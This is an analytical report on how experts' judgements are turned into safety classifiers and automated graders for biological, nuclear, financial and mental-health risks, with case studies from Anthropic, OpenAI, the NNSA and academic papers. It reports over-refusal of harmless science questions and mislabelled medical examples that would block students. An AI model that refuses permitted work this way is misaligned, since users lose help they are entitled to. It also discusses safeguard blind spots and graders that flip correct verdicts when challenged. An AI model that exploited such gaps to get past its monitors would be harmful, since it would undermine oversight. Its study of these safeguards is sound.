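Anthropic also writes its rules down, but uses them to train separate classifiers that monitor the conversation. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls these rules a "constitution", a document in ordinary language about what is allowed and what isn't. Anthropic generates artificial examples from the constitution to train the classifiers. It gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

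A chemist can read a set of rules in an afternoon and object to a particular sentence, which is much easier than checking thousands of training examples. The developer can then change the sentence and generate new examples. But a danger missing from the rules may never appear in those examples, and the homework illustration covers only the two easy ends of the range. OpenAI's taxonomy at least gives the difficult middle its own level. Anthropic doesn't mention who wrote the constitution or whether chemists and biologists reviewed the examples.

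In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% fewer than the original version. At that rate, the constitution can't be blocking large amounts of ordinary work. The rate is much weaker evidence about borderline science, since most of what people ask Claude presumably has nothing to do with pathogens or nerve agents. The later Sonnet 4.6 failed to answer almost a quarter of BioTIER's harmless prompts.

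A separate Anthropic constitution guides the Claude models themselves. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses it directly in training, including to rank responses, and that it relies more on principles than on rigid rules. It keeps some absolute bans, including one on help with bioweapons. Writing such a ban takes no expertise, but the model still has to recognise when answering a laboratory question would count as help.

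The Frontier Model Forum's biology taxonomy of July 2025 classifies safeguards rather than content. Four of its five groups cover limiting what a model can do, shaping how it responds, detecting misuse and controlling access. The fifth covers support for defences outside the company, such as the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The taxonomy also distinguishes measures inside the model, in the system around it and in society at large. A developer could use it to see whether all its safeguards are of one type, but not to decide which biology questions the model should answer. The Forum consulted biosecurity experts for the taxonomy and advises developers to aim safeguards at specific, plausible threat scenarios, but it doesn't supply the scenarios. It also notes that its members' safety frameworks don't specify which techniques suit biological risks.

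The Frontier Model Forum also reports that training specialised AI tools that work with biological data, such as protein design tools, to withhold dangerous outputs was still only a theoretical idea in 2025. One difficulty was that it was unclear what would count as a dangerous output from such a tool. Biologists need to define this before developers can write rules for training.

### When the threat model is wrong

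A mistake in the threat model can spread to the safeguards and tests based on it. OpenAI used the same taxonomy to train ChatGPT agent, to build the filter around it and to pick out accounts for review. When it hired people with doctorates relevant to biosafety to attack the system, it scored their results on a rubric drawn from the same threat model. If the experts had overlooked a route to harm, the model would answer questions about it, the filter would let the answers through, nobody would review the account, and the testers would earn no points on the rubric for finding it.

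Several layers of defence are supposed to guard against single mistakes, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends layers whose failures are uncorrelated. But layers that share a taxonomy will fail together wherever it has a gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make their errors less alike. That helps if one layer has learned a rule badly, but not if the rule itself is wrong and both layers have learned it.

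People who work from a different threat model have a better chance of finding the gap. In BioTIER, most models freely answered questions on one dangerous theme, possibly because of an inherited gap of this kind. Some defences in society are also independent, such as a DNA supplier's check of orders against its own list of pathogens, which doesn't rely on an AI company's list of critical steps.

A developer can revise its threat model. OpenAI promised in 2025 to revisit its assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort if conditions changed. Its examples of such changes were growing hostility between states, unexpectedly capable public models, and the spread of laboratories that run experiments to order. When the experts added a pathway, they corrected the threat model before the release, without waiting for an attack.

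To revise a threat model, though, someone has to notice that it is wrong. OpenAI's process for fixing problems after release mainly collects jailbreaks, which are ways to get answers that the policy forbids. A harmful answer that the policy allows isn't a jailbreak, so nobody has an obvious reason to report it. OpenAI did list incomplete policy coverage among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit. Developers also can't wait to learn from real biological attacks, which are fortunately rare. OpenAI said its capability assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how an attack would proceed.

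The system cards from 2026 do report changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes barriers throughout the chain of steps leading to severe harm, so an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. The safeguards therefore depend less on any single step that the experts may have misjudged, though the chain itself still comes from the threat model.

With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the rules also depend more on who is asking. OpenAI trained the model to apply a stricter boundary, covering a wider range of dual-use questions, when OpenAI switches it on for users flagged as high-risk. It also updated its cyberattack policy to account for models that act on their own. For biology, the filter around Astra blocks some dual-use laboratory help that the model itself hasn't learned to refuse. OpenAI's examples include improving a method for producing a toxin. The middle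 level of the taxonomy published in 2025 mentions only self-replicating agents, which toxins are not, so either the rules have expanded since then or the 2025 summary left part of them out.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra responded safely to 97.0% of dual-use biology prompts, up from 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and avoided needless refusals on 97.8% of harmless ones, down from 98.9%. SecureBio found a similar trade-off using its own policy. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the BioTIER requests it should refuse, up from 66.2%, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. SecureBio's result suggests that Astra did more than follow OpenAI's policy more closely.

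OpenAI's account of this training attributes the changes to growing agentic cyber risks and weak boundaries in earlier models, and mentions no biological pathway that OpenAI had misjudged. A developer can evidently change its rules within about a year. Stronger evidence for the reply would be a system card in which a developer identifies an assumption it has dropped and explains why.

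## Turning expert labels into classifiers and automated graders

Developers have to apply their written rules to millions of conversations, so they ask experts to judge a small sample and then build a model that imitates those judgements on the rest.

The experts first write a rubric, a scoring guide that describes what counts as harmful and how harmful it is. They use it to label a few hundred or a few thousand cases. Engineers then either train a model further on most of those cases (fine-tuning) or give a general-purpose model the rubric and ask it to apply it. Finally, they run the model on labelled cases it has not seen and count how often it reaches the experts' verdict. (The nuclear classifier mentioned earlier needed a different arrangement, because neither side could share its data.)

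The finished model may serve as a classifier for live messages or as an automated grader during testing or training. A grader's mistakes can spread to any model that learns from its scores, as in safe-completion training.

### A classifier for harmful advice

The UK's AI Security Institute built a classifier of this kind for everyday advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a study in which 2,302 people in the UK each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. About three-quarters of those who discussed these topics later reported that they had followed the advice, so a bad answer could have harmed them. The researchers wanted the classifier to check every message before a participant saw it.

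They started with nine advisers, including doctors, therapists and life coaches. In focus groups, the advisers wrote a rubric for each field with five levels, from 0 for insignificant harm to 4 for severe harm. They based the levels on how far the advice departed from best practice and how much psychological or physical harm it could cause. They also listed the topics that people were most likely to ask about and drafted examples for each level.

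GPT-4 used this material to write thousands of questions, each with an answer at an intended level of harm. Two professionals then graded each example independently. If their grades differed by more than one level, a third expert, who had not seen the first two grades, resolved the disagreement. This process produced 6,707 examples.

The graders often disagreed, so Luettgau and colleagues discarded the grades from graders who agreed least with the others and dropped 423 examples on which the grades were far apart. They then trained several open models on most of the remaining data and chose the small Llama 3.1 8B for the study.

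The trained model chose the correct level for 70% of examples it had not seen, and its mistakes were usually close to the correct level. The live study only required telling harmful advice from harmless advice, so the researchers trained a second version on levels 0 and 1 against levels 3 and 4, leaving out level 2. This version was right in 96% of 440 test cases, compared with 77% for the same model without the training and 93% for GPT-4o, which was also not trained for the task.

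The 96% comes from an easier task than the one the classifier faced in the study, because the researchers had removed advice that was rated level 2 or that divided the graders. Advice is more likely to fall into those groups when its quality depends on the person. Telling a depressed person to take a month off work, for example, could be good or bad, while telling them to stop taking their medication today is plainly bad. Participants' conversations could still contain advice that is hard to classify in this way.

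### What the live study could measure

During the study, GPT-4o wrote a new reply whenever the classifier flagged one. Luettgau and colleagues later read the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all GPT-4o messages potentially contained harmful advice. Without the classifier, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message.

The researchers had given some versions of GPT-4o detailed instructions to follow best practice and check for risks. These versions produced harmful advice about as often as the others. This suggests that a filter can add protection that instructions alone don't provide, although 22 participants are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the instructions.

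The figure of 22 is a minimum because the researchers read only the messages that the classifier had flagged. Those messages are enough to calculate the classifier's precision but not its recall. To estimate recall, professionals would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged messages. If about one message in 1,100 is harmful, even 5,000 messages would contain only four or five harmful ones, and the classifier should already have flagged most of those. Reading live traffic is therefore an inefficient way to find the harmful messages a classifier misses. A test set with many harmful cases is a useful substitute if the cases resemble real ones.

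False alarms did little harm in this study because they only made GPT-4o write another reply, so a developer could tolerate many of them. A filter that stops a scientist's work would need to raise fewer.

### A three-point lead over an older model

The trained classifier made about 18 mistakes on the 440 test cases, and GPT-4o made about 31. A difference that small is close to what chance alone could produce, and Luettgau and colleagues call GPT-4o's score only "descriptively lower".

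The trained classifier's lead over GPT-4o would probably disappear against the best general models of 2026. The test used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and a newer model would match the classifier by avoiding 13 of GPT-4o's 31 mistakes. The classifier also had little room to improve. Luettgau and colleagues trained models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which all scored 96% or 97%. Since the largest model did no better than one less than a twentieth of its size, the remaining mistakes probably have more to do with the labels than with the model. GPT-4o might also have done better in the original test if its instructions had included some of the experts' graded examples.

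A developer might still prefer the small classifier because it takes little enough compute to check every message and changes only when the developer changes it. A general model rented from another company may change without the developer's involvement, as the shifts in BioTIER scores between May and July 2026 showed.

If general models can classify content, experts no longer have to label thousands of training examples, but they still have to label the test set. GPT-4o's 93% accuracy could not have been measured without their labels.

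This reasoning applies best to fields like health and careers, where good advice is widely published and a general model's training data includes a lot of it. It is less convincing for disguised biological hazards, most of which gpt-oss-safeguard missed in LatchBio's test. A general model may require more expert input where knowledge is scarce or secret.

### Specialist classifiers built from generated examples

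In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to build a classifier for finance, health care and law with much less expert labour. They work at KAIST, a South Korean university, and KakaoBank, an online bank. One of their examples is the request "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assessed value to allow for risk, so hiding one can mislead investors or lenders. A classifier that hasn't learned this meaning may let the request through.

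Choi and colleagues collected technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o pick out the ones that someone could use in a harmful request. Three people then voted on which to keep, which left 2,646. GPT-4o wrote harmful and harmless requests based on these terms, and other models wrote answers to some of them. Three models from different developers sorted each item into one of 13 categories of harm or marked it harmless. The researchers kept an item only if at least two of the models chose the same category.

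The whole dataset has 58,928 items, 56,653 for training and 2,275 for testing. About a third of the training items concern the three specialist fields. The rest come from general safety datasets and real conversations with chatbots.

Choi and colleagues report their results as F1 scores, which combine precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

*F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. The cooking classifier described earlier, with 44% precision and 80% recall, would have an F1 score of 57%. The table gives some of the results on the specialist test, for requests and for answers.

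| Classifier | F1 on requests | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3% | 92.7% |
| ExpGuard without specialist training data | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 77.4% |
| Aegis-Guard, stricter version | 82.9% | 87.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1% | 84.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.5% | 0.6% |

OpenAI Moderation scored near zero, but it is a general tool for content such as hate speech, violence and sexual material. More than three-quarters of the harmful specialist items in the dataset are labelled as fraud or criminal planning. The comparison shows that a developer shouldn't rely on such a tool for financial or legal risks, but it is weak evidence of how well the tool detects the content it is designed for.

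Choi and colleagues emphasise that ExpGuard outscores WildGuard by 8.9 points on requests and 15.3 on answers. The specialist training data explains most of the lead on requests. Without it, ExpGuard's score there falls by eight points, to about WildGuard's level. But its score on answers falls by less than one point, so nearly all of that lead must come from something else, perhaps ExpGuard's bigger collection of general examples. Aegis-Guard, another general classifier, also comes within 5.5 points of ExpGuard on answers. Specialist data may matter less for answers because a harmful answer spells out what it is helping with, whereas a short request can hide its purpose in a single technical term.

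Even the eight-point gain may overstate what ExpGuard would achieve with real users. The specialist test items and the training items came from the same process, and the same models wrote and labelled both. ExpGuard could have learned how GPT-4o words harmful requests or how the three labelling models tend to vote, as well as something about finance or medicine. The general classifiers didn't have this advantage. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that generated requests may not capture the variety of real ones.

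### Which labels the experts checked

Choi and colleagues describe the 2,275 test items as annotated by experts, but experts checked only the 964 finance items. Those experts were co-authors with banking experience. The labels in medicine and law come from a vote of the three models.

In finance, the experts and the models agreed closely. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89 for requests and 0.98 for answers. Choi and colleagues argue that this also supports the models' labels in the other two fields.

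The finance result is encouraging because the people who checked the labels knew the field and had not produced them. However, they were auditing existing labels, and if they could see a model's label while choosing their own, they may have accepted some that they would not have chosen independently. An audit of finance labels also can't reveal mistakes specific to medicine.

At least one example suggests that such mistakes occur. A generated request asks how to press on a nerve in the wrist for up to 30 seconds, which is a standard test for carpal tunnel syndrome. One of the three models labelled the request harmless, but the other two labelled it harmful on the grounds that an untrained person might use the test to diagnose themselves. A doctor would probably recognise it as a routine examination that medical students have to learn. A classifier trained on many labels like this one would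 refuse those students' questions, and its score would go up if the test set contained the same mistake.

### Where experts should spend their time

Generated examples save experts from writing thousands of cases, but they can't show which cases are missing. Before any person considered ExpGuard's terms, the terms had to appear on Wikipedia and GPT-4o had to recognise them as sensitive. A hazard that specialists know from practice but rarely write about could be missed at either step. At the AI Security Institute, the advisers instead chose the topics before GPT-4 wrote anything, using their knowledge of what people ask professionals.

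Experts are also hard to replace for labelling the test set. Grading 6,707 examples twice takes more than 13,400 judgements, or about 450 hours at two minutes each. Grading only a test set of 550 examples twice would take about 37 hours. A developer with a limited budget could have experts grade only the test set and spend the savings on better experts or longer discussion of the difficult cases. Errors in the training labels would then matter less, because a sound test would reveal many of them.

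In 2025, OpenAI reported that people with master's degrees and doctorates in biology had helped create and validate its evaluation data while it designed its biological safeguards. It did not report how many people took part, how many cases they checked or how often they corrected a label, so outsiders can't tell how much difference they made.

Experts don't need to give every case the same attention. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested nine frontier models as graders and looked for signs that a verdict was likely to change if someone challenged it. The best inexpensive sign was how strongly the models agreed with one another at the start. A developer could therefore have several models grade each case and send the cases they disagree on to an expert.

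ExpGuard discarded the 4.8% of generated specialist items on which no two models chose the same category, and the AI Security Institute discarded the examples on which its experts differed most. This makes sense for training, since a model learns little from contradictory labels, but removing such cases from a test makes the classifier look better than it is. A developer could instead keep them as a separate test set and report those results alongside the main score.

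Experts should also check a random sample of the cases on which the models agree. Choi and colleagues chose models from different developers to make a shared misunderstanding less likely, but these models may have been trained on many of the same texts. If they all mistake a dangerous technical term for a harmless one, they will agree on the wrong label.

### Calibrating a grader against an expert

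OpenAI has used an automated grader to score answers to questions about biological risk. It compared the grader's scores with the judgement of a biosecurity expert and adjusted the rubric in response. Bringing a grader's verdicts into line with an expert's in this way is a form of calibration.

Adjusting a rubric has an advantage over adding training examples, because people can read the change and argue about it. If a grader keeps passing answers that contain the critical temperature for a hazardous synthesis, an expert can add a line about temperatures to the rubric. Another expert can then object that the line also penalises ordinary advice about boiling pasta.

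A rubric adjusted to fit a set of answers will do well on those answers, so the developer needs a fair number of fresh ones to test whether the grader matches the expert's standard. If the grader and the expert agree on 45 of 50 fresh answers, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

A grader's overall rate of agreement with the expert can also mislead. If only five answers in a hundred are dangerous, a grader that marks every answer safe will agree with the expert 95% of the time. The developer should therefore also report the grader's recall and false positive rate.

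Even if a grader very closely matches the one expert it was calibrated against, the comparison can't show whether another biosecurity expert would have marked the same answers differently.

### Copied errors and new kinds of case

A sceptic could object that automation spreads the experts' mistakes beyond a single conversation. If a cook misjudges a question, a classifier trained on that cook's labels repeats the mistake whenever a similar question comes up.

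The objection is strongest for mistakes that the experts share. Random errors from tiredness or misreading partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but a false belief that all the experts hold does not, and the usual test won't expose it. If experts mislabeled 5% of the test cases because of such a belief, a perfect classifier would score 95%, while one that had learned the experts' mistake could score 100%.

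This could affect the harmful-advice classifier, because the same process produced its training and test labels. Its 96% figure measures agreement with that group of professionals and their rubric. A second group that had not seen the rubric could grade some of the same cases, and any consistent difference between the groups would point to either a shared error or a real dispute within the profession. The finance audit of ExpGuard is closer to this kind of check, and its experts left most of the models' labels unchanged.

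A grader can also be unreliable without having learned anything wrong. In *Jagged Judges*, the nine models graded general safety cases, offensive text, political answers and writing that might have come from an AI. When the researchers repeated a request, added meaningless characters to it, or changed the order of two arguments, each model changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts on average. When the researchers disputed the verdicts with scripted objections, the models changed 25% to 71% of them, far more often from right to wrong than the reverse.

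These rates are probably higher than a developer would see in ordinary use, because the researchers selected cases on which the models were likely to be uncertain. The cases also did not come from specialist fields. A grader that scores each answer once, without discussing its verdict, would not face the objections. The smaller rates still matter for borderline cases, where a single run of the grader may produce a verdict by chance. Repeating the grading would show which verdicts are unstable, although a grader can give the same wrong verdict every time.

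New kinds of case are a bigger problem, because a grader's score on old cases is a poor guide to how it will do on them. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, point out that the harm from advice on health or money depends on the user's circumstances. A suggestion to skip meals might suit one person and endanger another who has an eating disorder. The AI Security Institute's examples each consisted of one message and one reply, and the researchers assumed that every question came from an adult who genuinely wanted advice. A score on those examples can't show how the classifier would handle advice to a teenager, or advice that is dangerous only because of something the user said ten messages earlier.

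Retraining can help when a developer knows what has changed. Choi and colleagues expanded ExpGuard's training dataset of more than 56,000 items with 270 specialist examples of attempts to get around a classifier. The new version caught more of these attempts than any of the general classifiers they compared it with, including attempts using methods the added examples did not cover. Because the addition was small and a model generated the examples, repairs of this kind need not take much expert time.

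However, someone first has to notice the new kind of case. A grader may give it a confident score even if nothing like it was in the training data, and several graders trained on similar data may agree. Experts would have a chance to spot it if they regularly labeled a small sample of recent conversations, including ones that the classifier passed. Their labels would also show whether the classifier's results still match expert judgment, which its original test score can't show.

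## Checking a classifier when neither side may share its data

An expert who labels test cases needs to see realistic ones and be free to explain each verdict. Both may be impossible when the subject is nuclear weapons. Many of the experts who know which technical questions matter work for governments, and much of what they know is classified, so they can't tell an AI company why a particular question is dangerous. The company's user conversations would make the most realistic test, but it has to protect its users' privacy.

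Biologists face a milder version of this problem because much of what they know is published. But a specialist who explains which detail an attacker is missing still creates an information hazard, a risk from spreading true information.

A company can't easily get around the secrecy by building its own test from public sources. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), describes how an undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The US government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A company that wrote a thorough set of weapons questions and answers might likewise be legally barred from sharing them.

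### How Anthropic and the NNSA built the classifier

Anthropic found a way to work within these limits with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. They began in April 2024 by testing Claude's capabilities. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming the models in a secure environment. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic's Marina Favaro said the government has "unique expertise" for evaluating some national security risks.

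The NNSA then used what it had learned to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it, and Anthropic built a classifier from the list.

To test the classifier without using real conversations, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless. It ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic revised the classifier in response, and the two organizations repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 test prompts.

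In the cooking example, the sauce company won't share its recipe with the developer, and the developer won't share its customers' conversations. The company's cook can still list warning signs, such as a customer who keeps comparing a homemade batch with the branded one. The developer then invents conversations with and without those signs, and the cook checks the classifier's verdicts on them without either side revealing its data.

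But the cook can't put every warning sign on the list. If the secret is an unusual ingredient, "asks about that ingredient" would be the best sign, but writing it down would give the secret away. Even building it into the classifier would be risky, because a customer could ask about one ingredient after another and see which one triggered a block. The NNSA may have had to leave out indicators for the same reason. If it did, the classifier could miss a question that is dangerous for a secret reason, and test prompts based on shareable examples probably wouldn't cover that question either.

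Anthropic also doesn't say how many NNSA staff checked the results, or whether they judged the prompts before seeing the labels and scores. It is therefore unclear how independent their verdicts were, as it was in the finance audit of ExpGuard.

### What zero false positives can show

Anthropic and the NNSA announced the classifier in August 2025. In preliminary testing, it labeled 96.2% of prompts correctly, detecting 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagging none of the harmless ones. Anthropic took this to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

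The test was too small to support much confidence in that. The calculations that follow are arithmetic based on the published rates, not results that Anthropic reported. If *p* is the share of test prompts that were harmful, the overall accuracy is

0.948*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 0.962

which gives a *p* of about 0.73. So about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts in total, about 219 were harmful and only 81 were harmless.

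A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless prompts would still make no mistakes on 81 of them about one time in 20. The test therefore can't rule out a false positive rate of up to about 3.7% at 95% confidence. (After *n* trials without an error, the upper limit is about 3/*n*.) The measured detection rate of 94.8% on 219 harmful prompts is compatible with a true rate of roughly 91% to 97%.

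Dangerous nuclear conversations are rare, so even a 3.7% false positive rate could mean flagging far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. If Claude's users had 10,000 conversations about nuclear subjects and ten were concerning, the classifier would catch nine or ten of those. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag at different false positive rates, and how large a test would be needed to rule out a rate higher than each one.

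| True false positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are concerning | Harmless test prompts needed, with none flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 370 | 2.5% | 81 |
| 1% | 100 | 9% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 49% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 90% | 30,000 |

The published test is consistent with every row. At the upper limit, a reviewer would read about 39 harmless conversations for each concerning one. At that rate, the classifier could still be a useful first screen, since the reviewer could leave more than 9,600 conversations unread, but it would be a poor basis for blocking answers or closing accounts.

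Anthropic could narrow this range without access to any secrets. Questions about reactor coursework, cancer treatment and arms control are easy to collect, and nuclear engineers without a security clearance could write thousands of them. The NNSA would only need to check whether the questions the classifier flagged were flagged correctly. The original test had nearly three harmful prompts for every harmless one, a sensible mix for measuring detection, but with too few harmless prompts to measure rare false alarms well.

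### Live conversations

When Anthropic began monitoring a percentage of Claude's traffic, the classifier raised false alarms. Events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic then used a second tool, hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. With the added context, the tool correctly identified these conversations as harmless.

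The false alarms show a weakness of synthetic tests. A person writing harmless nuclear prompts thinks of students, patients and engineers, but may not think of someone who has just read that a country's enrichment plant was bombed. That reader might ask how close the country was to a weapon, in much the same words as someone with worse motives. The live false positive rate can't be calculated from these false alarms, because Anthropic doesn't report how many there were or how many harmless conversations the classifier checked.

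The second tool helps a lot if it clears most false alarms with little effort. In the invented stream, clearing 90% of the 370 false alarms would leave 37. However, the tool only checks conversations the classifier has flagged, so it can't catch a dangerous one that the classifier missed.

Anthropic's main evidence that the classifier catches real cases comes from its own red teamers. The classifier flagged the deliberately concerning prompts they were using in routine tests, and they didn't know it was active. This was a fairer test than a planned demonstration, but testers who want to provoke a safeguard may be more obvious than someone who wants to avoid one. Anthropic reports that the classifier "performed well" on live traffic but doesn't give a detection rate.

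It would be hard to measure how often the classifier misses dangerous conversations in live use. NNSA staff could recognise a dangerous conversation that the classifier missed, but privacy rules keep them from browsing users' conversations. Anthropic's staff can review conversations under the company's own rules, but they may not know enough to recognise the danger. Even for the live false alarms, Anthropic says that it made the judgement that they were harmless itself. Synthetic prompts solved the data-sharing problem for the first test, but they can't solve it for checks of the classifier in live use.

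As a partial solution, the NNSA could write secret test prompts, run the classifier on them inside a secure facility, and give Anthropic only the detection rate. That would show whether the shareable list has left a serious gap. Anthropic doesn't mention such a test. A week after Anthropic's announcement, NNSA (2025) reported that Los Alamos National Laboratory was running OpenAI's reasoning models on a supercomputer on a classified network. The models were there for research, not safeguard testing, but their use shows that a commercial model can run on a classified system.

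### Probing a model that may know no secrets

The year of red teaming is open to a different objection. If NNSA staff failed to get dangerous information from Claude, their prompts may have been thorough and the model safe, or the model may have lacked the knowledge, in which case even careless prompts would have failed. Claude was presumably not trained on classified weapons data, so a clean result would be weak evidence of how good the prompts were or of what a model trained on such data would do.

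This is a strong objection to treating the red teaming as proof of safety, but a weaker one to the classifier. The classifier judges what a conversation is about, so it can recognise someone who is trying to develop a weapon even if Claude could not have helped. The NNSA's staff also drew on their own knowledge of weapons for the list of indicators, so the list didn't have to depend on what Claude revealed.

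A model also doesn't need secret training data to be a concern. Phillips worked from public sources, and a model can gather and combine those far faster than a student could in 1976. But a design on paper is still far from a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) identifies access to nuclear material, rather than knowledge, as the main obstacle for an attacker.

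The objection does apply to the list if the red teaming influenced which indicators the NNSA chose. Testers learn which lines of questioning matter partly by seeing which ones work. If every line failed because the model lacked the knowledge, they would have learned less about how a more capable model might be misused. The NNSA would then need to repeat the red teaming as models improve.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, has criticised Anthropic's evidence for a different system, which the company had not released. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she objects that Anthropic gave no false positive rates and that withholding the system keeps experts from validating the company's claims. The evidence for the nuclear classifier is better on both counts, since Anthropic published a false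 positive result and government specialists took part. But outsiders still can't examine the prompts or the indicators. In a statement published by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf also argues that AI labs are eroding "tried-and-true evaluation approaches" in favour of vague claims. An engineer who uses such approaches would want to know how many trials produced a result of zero errors.

### Little sign of adoption

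Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy the arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported Anthropic's plan to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. More than a year later, no other developer appears to have announced doing so. The Forum's January 2026 update mentions classifiers only as something developers could use, and doesn't report that any member has adopted this one. A company might use such a classifier without announcing it, so the lack of announcements is only weak evidence that none has.

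The update also suggests why the approach may be hard to extend. At workshops held by the Forum, nuclear security experts pointed out that outsiders can make little progress on weapons risks without classified information. The Forum concluded that developers can avoid this problem by focusing on earlier steps, namely the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. But it acknowledged that much of the critical information about protecting those facilities is also sensitive or classified. The experts also found it hard to identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful by itself, because an attack might depend on combining public facts about a site's layout, suppliers and staff. A list of indicators for weapons development would miss many questions about such facts.

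The arrangement also depends on one agency, the NNSA, which a developer can't replace as it could a virologist. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* reports that later, during a dispute over military use of Claude, President Trump's orders led the Department of Energy, the NNSA's parent department, to begin reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. If such a review ended the cooperation, Anthropic could keep running the classifier but would lose the people best able to tell it when the indicators were out of date.

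### Three tiers for hazardous findings

After experts check a safeguard, the developer has to decide how much of the result to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes three levels of disclosure for tests of biological risk. The last column of the table applies these levels to the nuclear classifier, which the Forum did not do.

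| Tier | Who sees it | What it covers | Possible equivalent for the nuclear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, models tested, safe examples, main findings and limitations | Error rates and number of test prompts |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of results | List of risk indicators |
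| 3 | Those responsible for protecting against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets | Harmful prompts that the classifier missed |

The tiers are precautionary, so information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it is safe. The Forum is concerned about attention hazards as well as information hazards, because a report with no technical detail might still alert someone to a kind of misuse they had not considered.

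Some information can change tiers depending on the test result. For example, a report would normally name the models tested, but should withhold a model's name if the test found a weakness that an attacker could exploit. The developer could share the weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

This rule makes sense for each finding, but it can distort the public record. A developer can publish a reassuring result in detail but may keep an alarming one private for safety reasons. Some of the experts the Forum consulted wanted more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. Their argument also applies to a claim that a classifier misses very little. Publishing the number of test prompts would be safe and would let readers do the arithmetic themselves.

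Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), on its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, is a redacted copy of a fuller internal document. The company removed information that could help attackers, along with proprietary information and unfinished analyses. Only the first of these was removed for safety reasons, and a reader of the public version may not be able to tell why a particular passage is missing.

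## When qualified experts disagree

Unlike the NNSA's staff, mental health clinicians can usually explain their judgments without revealing secrets, so researchers have been able to measure how often they agree. This makes mental health a good field for testing the argument's third premise, that experts agree well enough to serve as a standard. The stakes are also high, as OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

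### OpenAI's work with more than 170 clinicians

OpenAI recruited psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from a pool of nearly 300 people who between them have practised in 60 countries. Each did at least one of four tasks: writing ideal answers to prompts about mental health, analysing the models' answers, rating how safe those answers were, and commenting on OpenAI's general approach. OpenAI doesn't report how many did the rating.

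OpenAI wrote taxonomies of good and undesired answers in three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the model. Outside experts reviewed the definitions. OpenAI then used the taxonomies both to train a new version of GPT-5 and to evaluate it. It estimated that, compared with the August 2025 version, the new version gave answers that fell short of the taxonomies' standards 65% less often in the first two areas and 80% less often in the third.

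The company therefore defined both the target and the measure, as it did in its automated tests of safe-completion training. So the fall shows better compliance with the taxonomies, but it does not show that the taxonomies are right.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests in which other models graded answers against OpenAI's policies. From the older version to the newer one, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 93% on mental health and from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance. OpenAI built the tests from cases its existing models handled badly, so the older version was bound to score low. The increase is therefore much larger than typical users would notice.

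The clinicians' own comparison is better evidence. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. These figures can't be compared directly with the 65% to 80% figures, which are based on a different older model and different conversations. OpenAI calls the clinicians independent, but doesn't say whether any of them had also helped write the ideal answers.

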